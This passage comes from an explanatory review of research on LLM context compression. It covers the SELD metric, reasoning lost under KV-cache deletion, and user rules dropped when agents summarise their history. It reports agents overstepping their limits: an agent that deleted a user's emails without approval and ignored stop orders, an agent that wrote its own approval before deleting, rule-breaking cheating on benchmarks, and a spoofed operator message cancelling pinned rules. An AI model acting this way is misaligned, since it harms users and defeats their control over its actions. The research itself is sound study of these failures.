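SELD = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists, so a score of 0 means that the pattern of preferences is identical.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the question is which side of the road to drive on. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Original guide | Driving rule deleted | Control sentence deleted |
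|---|---|---|---|
| right | 90.01% | 90.01% | 80.17% |
| left | 9.00% | 9.00% | 16.00% |
| both | 0.90% | 0.09% | 3.19% |
| unknown | 0.09% | 0.90% | 0.64% |

The model answers "right" in all three cases. Deleting the driving rule makes "unknown" ten times as likely and "both" a tenth as likely. Deleting the control sentence doesn't change the model's ranking of the tokens or their relative spacing, but makes the model less confident in all its preferences.

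In the original column each probability is ten times the next, so base-10 logarithms give round numbers. (The base only rescales the lists, so it does not affect the result.) After centring, the lists are:

- Original: 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5
- Driving rule deleted: 1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5
- Control sentence deleted: 1.05, 0.35, −0.35, −1.05

For the deleted driving rule, the products sum to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 4. Both lists have a length of √5, so the cosine is 4/5 and SELD is 0.2. For the control, the products sum to 3.5. The lengths are √5 and 0.7 × √5, which also multiply to 3.5, so the cosine is 1 and SELD is 0.

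The other two measures wrongly show a larger effect from deleting the control than from deleting the driving rule. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.011 for the control and 0.004 for the driving rule. The answer's log-probability falls by 0.12 when the control is deleted and does not fall when the driving rule is deleted.

An identity explains the difference:

‖**a** − **b**‖² = (‖**a**‖ − ‖**b**‖)² + 2 ‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖ × SELD.

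The left side is the squared distance between the two lists. The first term on the right is the change in confidence, and the second is the change in pattern. The distance of 2 for the driving rule comes entirely from the change in pattern (0 + 2 × 5 × 0.2), while the distance of 0.45 for the control comes entirely from the change in confidence. Lei and Liu prove that Jensen-Shannon divergence becomes proportional to this mixed distance as the temperature rises.

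One real case, which Lei and Liu chose as an illustration, follows the same pattern. The question is whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place, and the correct answer is no. Olmo-3-7B answered "No" with the full text, with the sentence giving Lang's birthplace deleted, and with an equally long sentence about an expedition he led until 1914 deleted instead. SELD was about 3.7 times as high for deleting the birthplace as for deleting the expedition, while Jensen-Shannon divergence was thousands of times higher for the expedition. Among pairs with unchanged answers, there were 535 in which SELD ranked the evidence deletion higher and Jensen-Shannon divergence did not, but SELD failed to rank it higher in 528.

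### Results

When the answer stayed the same, SELD scored the evidence deletion higher in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 70.3% for Jensen-Shannon divergence and 53.9% for answer likelihood, barely better than chance. SELD's lead over Jensen-Shannon divergence ranged from 7.4 points for Olmo-3-7B to 15.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. When the answer changed, its average lead fell to 4.9 points.

A method that never runs the reader model came closer than either. Lei and Liu compared the two deleted sentences using an off-the-shelf re-ranker, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a question. It passed 75.7% of the same pairs. For the smallest reader, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SELD's lead was too small to establish that it was better than the re-ranker.

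Most of the signal lies in words the model would almost never produce. The score passed 73.2% of pairs when computed from only the 10 most likely tokens, and 78.6% with the top 100. With the whole vocabulary it passed 82.3% on the same average, and removing the 1,000 most likely tokens left it at 82.4%. This is probably because a model computes every token's score from the same internal state, so a change in that state also changes the scores of irrelevant words. An angle computed directly from the internal state passed 82.5% of pairs, compared with 82.7% for SELD.

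Compressors seldom delete exactly one sentence, so Lei and Liu also edited real compressor outputs. They started with text that LLMLingua-2 had shortened. In one copy, they removed every supporting word that the compressor had kept. In the other, they removed the same number of non-supporting words with similar compressor scores. They then added other dropped words to both copies until all the prompts were equally long. For Provence, they removed one kept sentence from each copy.

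| Compressor | Retained fraction | Pairs | SELD | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.25 | 6,491 | 75.9% | 66.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.50 | 3,702 | 83.2% | 74.4% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.75 | 801 | 89.7% | 75.9% |
| Provence | varies | 258 | 73.3% | 60.7% |

These figures include pairs whose answers changed. At a retained fraction of 0.50, among pairs where the answer was the same for the original, the compressed text and both edited copies, SELD passed 77.6% and Jensen-Shannon divergence passed 63.9%. The Provence sample is small, and Lei and Liu draw no conclusion from it about silent loss. Because lengths had to match exactly, only 3,702 of 9,656 question-model combinations qualified at 0.50, and those from 2WikiMultiHopQA had much shorter contexts than the rest.

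### What the check cannot do, and what it costs

SELD's advantage disappeared when Lei and Liu stopped controlling the edits. They compared ordinary LLMLingua-2 outputs of similar length and checked whether the one that kept less supporting text had the higher score. SELD and Jensen-Shannon divergence did equally well, both close to chance. Lei and Liu also used each score to pick the best of four compressed versions of a context. Answers from the chosen versions scored 50.8 out of 100 with SELD and 51.0 with Jensen-Shannon divergence, compared with 43.3 for a random choice and 66.4 for the best possible one.

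A developer usually has one compressed prompt and wants to know whether to trust it. SELD can show which of two equal cuts to the same text removed the evidence, but no fixed score separates good prompts from bad ones because the scale varies by question. A developer would have to calibrate the score for each question. A larger model used as a judge may do as well as SELD. Lei and Liu had Qwen2.5-32B judge whether Provence's outputs contained enough information. In 23 comparisons, SELD did better in 4, the judge in 8, and the rest were inconclusive.

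SELD does not replace answer comparison either. In a test on long documents of how well each method flags outputs that lost a good answer, answer comparison scored about 97 and SELD 72 to 79, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a separate test that counted both changed answers and silent losses, combining the two methods scored 2.8 points higher than SELD alone and 16.2 points higher than answer comparison alone.

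SELD also requires the reader model to process the original prompt for every question, which is the work that compression saves. This took about 50 milliseconds in total with Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts of 150 to 512 tokens, but those prompts are too short to show how long a 100,000-token document would take. SELD is therefore better suited to testing a compressor before release than to checking every prompt. It also needs the question, so it cannot check an agent's summary against requests that the user has not made yet.

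Finally, SELD needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which developers can get from models they run themselves. OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 tokens per position, and support varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a request for 20 works on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini. A version of SELD limited to 20 tokens might still be useful, given the result with 10, but the researchers looked up the same tokens under both contexts, whereas the interface returns a separate top 20 for each. Developers without full probabilities have to check the text itself or use a model trained to refuse when evidence is missing.

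Lei and Liu tested only English questions that require several facts, and used reader models with at most 14 billion parameters. SELD's lead over Jensen-Shannon divergence was greatest for the largest of these models, but no one has shown that it holds for models the size of GPT-6 Astra.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Lei and Liu also tried to test methods that delete KV-cache entries, but the software did not reproduce the uncompressed model's output even with nothing deleted. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) examines whether a model that keeps its correct answer under those methods can still explain it.

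The researchers first let Qwen3-8B reason through a problem with its full cache and saved the reasoning. They then gave the same reasoning back to the model, compressed only the part of the cache that held it, and had the model write its final response. Every method therefore started from identical text. Ten methods deleted all but 256 cache entries, which is about 2% for a typical mathematics problem. The eleventh, KIVI, kept every entry but stored it at only 2-bit precision.

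Claude Sonnet 4 judged the final answer and the explanation separately. A human checked 400 of its verdicts on the explanations and agreed with 94.6% of them. An answer with a missing or only partly correct explanation counted as a failure.

The table shows results on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. For the last column, the researchers inserted a false statement into the saved reasoning, such as "The correct answer is 69" for a problem whose answer is 70.

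| Method | Correct answers | Correct answers with flawed or missing reasoning | Answer unchanged by a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 67.4% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| KIVI (all entries, 2-bit) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 90.7% |
| SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| AdaKV | 48.5% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| LagKV | 36.3% | 48.3% | 43.0% |
| KNorm | 15.2% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

SnapKV kept more correct answers than any other deletion method, but about two-thirds of those answers lacked a valid explanation. KIVI's results suggest that the damage comes from deleting entries, not from using less memory.

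To exclude problems that the model had never explained properly, Ai and colleagues looked only at cases where the full-cache explanation was valid and the model gave the same correct answer with the full and compressed caches. SnapKV made the explanation invalid in 64.8% of these cases, and KIVI in 4.2%.

The saved reasoning often states or strongly hints at the answer, so a few surviving cache entries can be enough to recover it, while the steps that justify it are spread over thousands of tokens. In 94% of SnapKV's flawed explanations, the model gave the answer first and then built an unsupported derivation around it, compared with 58% for the full cache. Ai and colleagues do not claim to know which entries hold the answer and which hold the steps.

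Losing the steps can make a model more likely to change its answer after a false statement. On the problem whose answer is 70, the model kept its answer with the full cache, switched to 69 with LagKV, and answered 137 with a method called HeadKV. In a test of clinical calculations, AdaKV lowered accuracy only from 43.8% to 41.1%, but the share of answers the model kept after a false statement fell from 96.2% to 68.9%.

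How much damage an accuracy test misses depends on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, LagKV matched the full cache in accuracy (57.9% against 57.7%), but 90.2% of its correct answers lacked valid reasoning. So did 42.3% of the full-cache model's correct answers, because a model can guess the right option. On RULER, which requires finding facts in 32,000 tokens of text, the damage did show up in accuracy, which fell from 78.9% to between 27.7% and 61.2% under the deletion methods.

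Keeping up to 8,192 entries restored much of the accuracy on AIME, but the explanations remained worse than with the full cache. The gap was smaller when the researchers compressed the cache while the model was still reasoning, as a deployed system would. With 2,048 entries on the 30 AIME problems from 2026, accuracy fell from 56.7% to between 23.3% and 26.7% for SnapKV, HeadKV and AdaKV. Few of the remaining correct answers had flawed reasoning, though each method had only seven or eight correct answers. On GPQA, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose only from 23.7% to between 25.3% and 31.1%. Deleting steps before the model finishes reasoning mostly produces wrong answers, which an accuracy test can detect. Such a test is most likely to miss the loss when the model has already reached its answer and only the explanation still depends on the deleted steps.

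## What happens to a user's rules when an agent's history is summarised?

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when it summarised its history. Researchers have since tested how often rules like hers disappear from an agent's summary, and how often the agent then breaks them.

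### The inbox incident

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. In posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she showed that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot of the chat shows the agent running commands to search for old emails and move them to the trash. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, told the agent to stop at 6:02 and told it again in capitals at 6:03, but the commands continued. She finally ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

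Reports differ on how many emails she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

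The cause is also uncertain. Yue says the procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. Her explanation is plausible because she gave the instruction only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction.

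But none of these accounts reproduces the summary, and TechCrunch wrote in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what happened. Yue also wrote that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but that she might have missed something. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the deletions had begun.

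### An experiment with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on this incident. In 100 sessions, their agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its mailbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000 tokens, so the agent could not read everything without triggering it. The delete tool took effect immediately, with no separate approval step. After compaction, the user sent only messages like "Keep going."

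The researchers generated the summaries with Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The prompt includes a request for any constraints the user mentioned, but the summaries kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions.

| Rule in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

In 47 sessions the rule had disappeared but the agent deleted nothing, so checking only the agent's actions would have missed the loss.

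Wang and colleagues compacted 20 histories and continued each one five times, with a different phrase each time, so the 100 sessions provide less evidence than 100 separate summaries would. The 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule come from only five summaries. With a sample of 20, the true share of summaries that keep the rule could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

The researchers then continued from the same summaries but restated the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same reply, and eventually deleted eight emails. This may be because the summary had already changed the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary described the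 job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

### Side constraints and how to test for them

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a user's requirement or preference about how the system does a task, which still applies in later turns. Removing the constraint leaves the goal unchanged but changes which ways of reaching that goal are acceptable. The constraint applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or until the situation it covers ends. They distinguish five types of side constraint.

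| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to tools | Never include my name in a reply |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

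Their test suite, CONPACT, puts one such rule into a long history, compacts the history, and checks whether the rule survived. An earlier version of the paper, *Lost in Compaction*, calls the rules "session constraints" and the suite COMPINT.

The histories are about 100,000 tokens long and come from three sources. Some join about 128 real ChatGPT conversations, some join about seven records of an agent using tools, and the rest are single runs of a research agent. With 50 histories from each source and 15 rules, each method has 750 tests per source. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still stated the rule, and it agreed with a human on all 50 examples that both labelled.

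### How many rules survive

On average, 17% of users' rules survived summarisation. The table shows the share that survived with each method when the rule was in the user's first message. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are the sources of the summarisation prompts.

| Method | Agent records | Research runs | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
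| Qwen3-30B (Anthropic) | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Anthropic) | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (Anthropic) | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (Pi) | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Anthropic) | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Pi) | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% is the plain average of these 24 figures, but GPT-5.4-mini averages 50% and the other methods average 6%. The first two methods were very unlikely to preserve the rules. One keeps only the last five turns, which drops a rule given in the first turn, and the other, LLMLingua-2, had to cut 100,000 tokens to 500. GPT-5.4-mini is the only commercial model in the table. Testing it on histories of 220,000 tokens cost about $800, and Wang and colleagues judged the same tests too expensive for flagship models with million-token windows.

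Rules were hardest to preserve in chats. Each chat history joins unrelated conversations and contains 257 user messages on average, so a summariser could reasonably assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applies. Few people hold conversations like that. But joining cannot explain the losses in the research runs. At 100,000 tokens, each of those runs was a single record, and every open model still lost at least 80% of the rules.

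The experiment also tests summaries alone, whereas deployed agents keep other text beside them. Codex, for example, keeps the user's recent messages, which would probably preserve any rule in the research runs because those runs have only one user message. In real coding sessions, compaction keeps about 81% of users' constraints, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), but it drops rules about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

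Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software) without any experiment in mind. Each came with the record of a coding agent that had worked on the issue. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated the rule as they worked.

### Length, position and wording

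With the better summarisers, about 90% of the rules in the agent records survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell steadily as the history grew. The summaries hardly grew. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. An agent could compact earlier to protect its rules, but it would have to compact more often, and each round is another chance to lose them. Wang and colleagues did not test that trade-off. *The Compaction Cliff* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found that only 10% of safety-critical rules survived five rounds of standard compaction.

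A rule's position also affects whether it survives. In the agent records, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised these to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rule survives better the closer it is to the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end of the history. This is bad for users, who tend to set rules at the start.

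Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarisation by repeating or stressing it. Repetition helped most up to about ten statements of the rule, and the benefit levelled off by about thirty. In the agent records, with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and using both raised it to 37%.

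Retention also improved when Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summarisation prompt telling the model to preserve every standing rule from the user. On the chats, it rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B, so most rules were still lost.

### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

To see what the losses do to behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked a model a two-choice question after compaction, with one answer that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. A model that has never seen the rule will still pick the obedient answer about half the time. They correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

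effective retention = (score after compaction − score without the rule) ÷ (score with the rule restated − score without the rule).

In a hypothetical example, a model picks the answer that follows a rule 50 times in 100 when the rule is never stated, 90 times when it is stated right after the summary, and 60 times when it was stated in the history before compaction. Effective retention is then (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.25, which means compaction preserved a quarter of the effect the rule has when stated right after the summary.

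With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 46.1% on the agent records without the rule, 98.4% with it restated and 60.7% after compaction. This gives an effective retention of 0.28, where Wang and colleagues treat 1 as lossless. But the model scored only 65.1% when it had the full history, with the rule still in its first message, which would be an effective retention of 0.36. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the model's difficulty in following a rule from 100,000 tokens earlier, and compaction adds 4.4 points.

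Compaction reduced obedience to the rules more when the model could act freely than when it chose between two answers. For six of the rules, Wang and colleagues gave the model tools and let it write its own reply. It obeyed the rule in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule restated. On two-choice questions about the same six rules, it scored 66.0% with the full history and 49.3% after compaction. In one example, the user had asked the assistant to draft emails but never send them. After compaction, when asked to let Sarah know that the user would be late, the model sent the email.

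Compression reduced compliance much less for the rules from GitHub issues. LLMLingua-2 kept only 0.8% of them, yet the model still chose the answer that followed the rule 80.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% when the researchers restated the rule. Many of these rules probably require what a careful programmer would do anyway.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, still followed a rule after their history was summarised. Each session began with a rule, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. Software checked the resulting tool call for violations, such as an email address outside the company. The models carried out the forbidden action in none of the sessions where the full history contained the rule, in 30% after the history was summarised once, and in 47% when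 they were given no rule.

The increase came almost entirely from rules that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Violations of these rules rose by 50 points. For rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by 6 points on average.

Chen also found that, in a group of five models, none of the 90 sessions whose summaries kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 whose summaries lost it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found no loss of control when a compacted history preserved the limits on an agent's authority, and a loss-of-control rate of 87% when it omitted them. Ordinary users should expect lower rates, because these tests end with a request or opportunity to break the rules.

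The model that writes the summary mattered more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Shorter summaries also lost more rules. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Most of Chen's tests used tight limits on purpose, so the 30% is not an estimate for agents that write long summaries.

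Compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, because agent software usually doesn't compact that message. It increased violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message and by 45 points for rules in a memory entry. A memory entry therefore protects a rule only if the software reloads it after compaction.

### Storing the rules separately

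Wang and colleagues address this by extracting the rules separately instead of relying on the summariser to keep them. A second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each new user message for standing rules. It also receives the assistant's previous reply, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the list of rules found so far, so that it does not add duplicates. It writes each new rule as one sentence, and the software appends the whole list to the summary at every compaction.

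| History | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the extractor | Obeyed, summary alone | Obeyed, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent records | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research runs | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

These are averages over the summarisers, excluding GPT-5.4-mini. The scores with the list are far above gpt-oss-120b's scores with the full history (59% to 71%), because the list puts the rules right next to the question.

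The extractor needs no training and no change to the main model, but it adds a model call for every user message. On the researchers' hardware, these calls took 0.03 seconds for a research run with one message and up to about 13 seconds for a chat with hundreds of messages.

The extractor missed action rules most often, keeping 88.2% of them overall and 82.7% in the chats, compared with 97.1% of preferences. Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to", was an action rule. The extractor might also discard it because its prompt tells the model to record only instructions that would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later, and to leave out uncertain cases. Yue's instruction could easily look like one about a single inbox. The inbox experiment tested restating the rule, which does not depend on the extractor recognising it.

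The list can also go out of date because the extractor, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. Their scores count only the rules it finds, so they do not show how often it turns a one-off request into a standing rule. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy in a document the agent opened.

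Chen tested a similar remedy, called pinning, in which the software copies each rule word for word back into the context after every compaction. Pinning removed all violations in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history, so pinning did not make them refuse more. However, violations occurred in 17% of sessions when a recent message, made to look like it came from the operator, cancelled the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered that to 10%.

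Both remedies restore the rule to the model's context but rely on the model to obey it. In the inbox experiment, the model still made unauthorised deletions in 13 sessions where the rule was restated. A delete tool that could not run until the user clicked to approve would have prevented those deletions, and the ones in the 30 sessions without the reminder, whatever the summary contained.

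## Does summarising its history make an agent do worse work?

An agent that forgets a user's rule, such as a ban on internet access, can still write a working program. Studies disagree on whether compaction makes agents worse at their tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle and colleagues summarised the history of strong models up to dozens of times in one run and mostly found no drop in scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found that agents failed more than 40% of tasks they had solved reliably before compaction. Much of the difference depends on whether the agent can read the lost information again. A coding agent's progress is in its files, whereas a web research agent's findings may exist only in its context.

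### Long tasks with the work saved on disk

Salle and colleagues ran every model inside the same agent program, OpenCode, so that differences in tools and prompts could not affect the comparison. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a context window of 400,000. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent must write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model by further training.

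They then varied the threshold at which OpenCode compacted the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. If each summary harmed the work, the low thresholds should have given lower scores.

Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted only about once per run even at the lowest threshold, so its steady scores don't show whether compaction hurts its work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion.

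GPT-5.4 performed steadily even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex got worse after about eight, so the number of compactions does not explain the fall. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and recover better from them, or that models built for million-token windows may have had more training on continuing after compaction. They could not separate these two explanations.

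The flat scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each PaperBench score for one model at one threshold comes from about six runs (two on each of three papers), too few to reveal a small loss. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission.

The researchers also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. None of them beat the default, in which the model summarises its own history.

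| Strategy | What changes | PaperBench result |
|---|---|---|
| Default summary | Nothing | GPT-5.4 scores 0.59, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| Pruning tool outputs | OpenCode also clears all but about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output | Close to the default for every model |
| Saving the history | The summary gives the location of a file with the full history | No gain; GPT-5.3-Codex falls to about 0.24 |
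| Discarding reasoning | OpenCode removes the model's older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43 |
| Smaller summariser | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43, GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 showed no measurable loss under any of the strategies. A developer who tests a cheaper summariser on one model therefore can't assume it will suit another. The saved file probably didn't help because most of what the agents needed was already in their project files. On ProgramBench, where those files hold nearly everything the agents need, the choice of strategy made no significant difference to any model.

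### How losses build up over repeated summaries

In the same runs, summarising harmed the retention of rules more than it harmed scores. The ProgramBench instructions forbid the agent to copy the original program, to use the internet, or to submit anything but an original implementation. OpenCode's summary replaces the whole history, including these instructions, so a rule stays in the context only if the summary restates it. The summarisation prompt asks for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Even so, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

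The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one and the messages since, so it cannot recover a dropped rule from the context. If a rule survived each round with probability *p*, it would survive *n* rounds with probability *p*ⁿ. That formula gives a loss of about 23% per round in Zahn and Chana's test, where 46% of rules survived three rounds, and about 37% in *The Compaction Cliff*, where 10% survived five.

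The formula does not fit ProgramBench well. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, so the tenth should have kept under 3%, but it kept about 36%. The rate of loss is probably not constant, because some models usually restate the rules and others rarely do. On average, summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models also compacted far more often, so part of the rise in missing rules from the first summary to the thirtieth may come from their making up more of the later summaries.

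Chance also affects what a summary keeps. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model given the same history and prompt writes a different summary on every call, and the length and content vary more as the history grows. A developer who finds the rules intact in one summary has therefore learned little about whether the next one will keep them.

Salle and colleagues studied what compaction loses when a person is steering the agent, using 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Their explanation is that the summariser records what the agent needs in order to continue, and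 an agent can continue without knowing about a prohibition, though it may then violate it. The agent can also find a half-built feature in the code, but the code rarely records that the user wanted something left untouched.

It is less clear that the lost rules led to cheating, and the timing differed by model. According to Salle and colleagues' appendix, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The same was true of only 1 of GPT-5.4's 11 violating runs and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's 10. Most of those GPT runs broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. In their main text, Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out lost rules as the cause, but their appendix shows that this holds only for Opus 4.6.

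The GPT models dropped most rules at nearly every compaction anyway, so that timing does not prove that the omission mattered. A fairer comparison treats each pairing of a summary and a rule as one case and counts how often the agent broke the rule before the next summary. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and surviving rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the real sessions, among requirements that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that had been dropped and 26 of the 137 that had been kept, which is also inconclusive.

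*Governance Decay* found a much stronger link, but each of its sessions ended with a request to do something the rule forbade. In ProgramBench nobody asks the agent to go online, so it can forget the ban for hours without consequence.

Salle and colleagues also rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average regardless of how many compactions a run had. The rescored results fell from 0.03 below average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Long runs compact more often and leave more time for cheating, so compaction may not be the cause of the drop.

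### Cutting off a run and continuing from a summary

Chen and colleagues tested only tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, so that a failure after compaction would be hard to blame on the task's difficulty. This left 200 tasks: 79 web-research questions, 96 software fixes, and 25 longer jobs with files and tools from an internal suite. For each task, they cut off one successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had a model compress the history to 10% of its original size. The agent then tried to finish the task with its original instructions word for word and the summary in place of the history.

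The researchers tested twelve models as summarisers and kept the agent that did the work the same within each type of task. On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It completed 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser, and 46.0% with summaries from the weakest, a difference of 22.5 points.

The headline figure probably overstates the harm to a deployed agent. After the cut, the agent could take only as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point, a limit that the other two runs used to qualify a task did not have to meet. More than 90% of the failures were agents that ran out of actions, and even the coding runs that succeeded used a median of 86% of their allowance. A deployed agent could usually have carried on, so the result is better read as evidence that compaction makes agents do extra work, which sometimes makes them fail the task.

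Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and compare every summary with the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Among failed attempts, the share in which the agent repeated finished work was 18 percentage points higher when its summaries had omitted an important fact.

A summary can distort an agent's history by turning an open question into a conclusion. For example, an agent may note that a function is probably the source of a bug, and the summary may leave out "probably". Chen and colleagues found this error in 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped early, usually with a wrong result, and in 46.0% of those in which it ran out of actions. They counted errors only in failed attempts, so it is unknown how often successful agents overcame the same error.

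One such error arose on a question asking who published an article about a critic whom an academic had called "a gift to the world". The critic was the novelist Chinua Achebe, but after 145 rounds of searching the agent still had no candidate. Many of its search results were spam pages that had copied the question and labelled it a crossword clue. The summary by Qwen 3.7 Plus recorded as fact that the critic's name has seven letters, though "Achebe" has six. The agent found the answer anyway after 17 more rounds.

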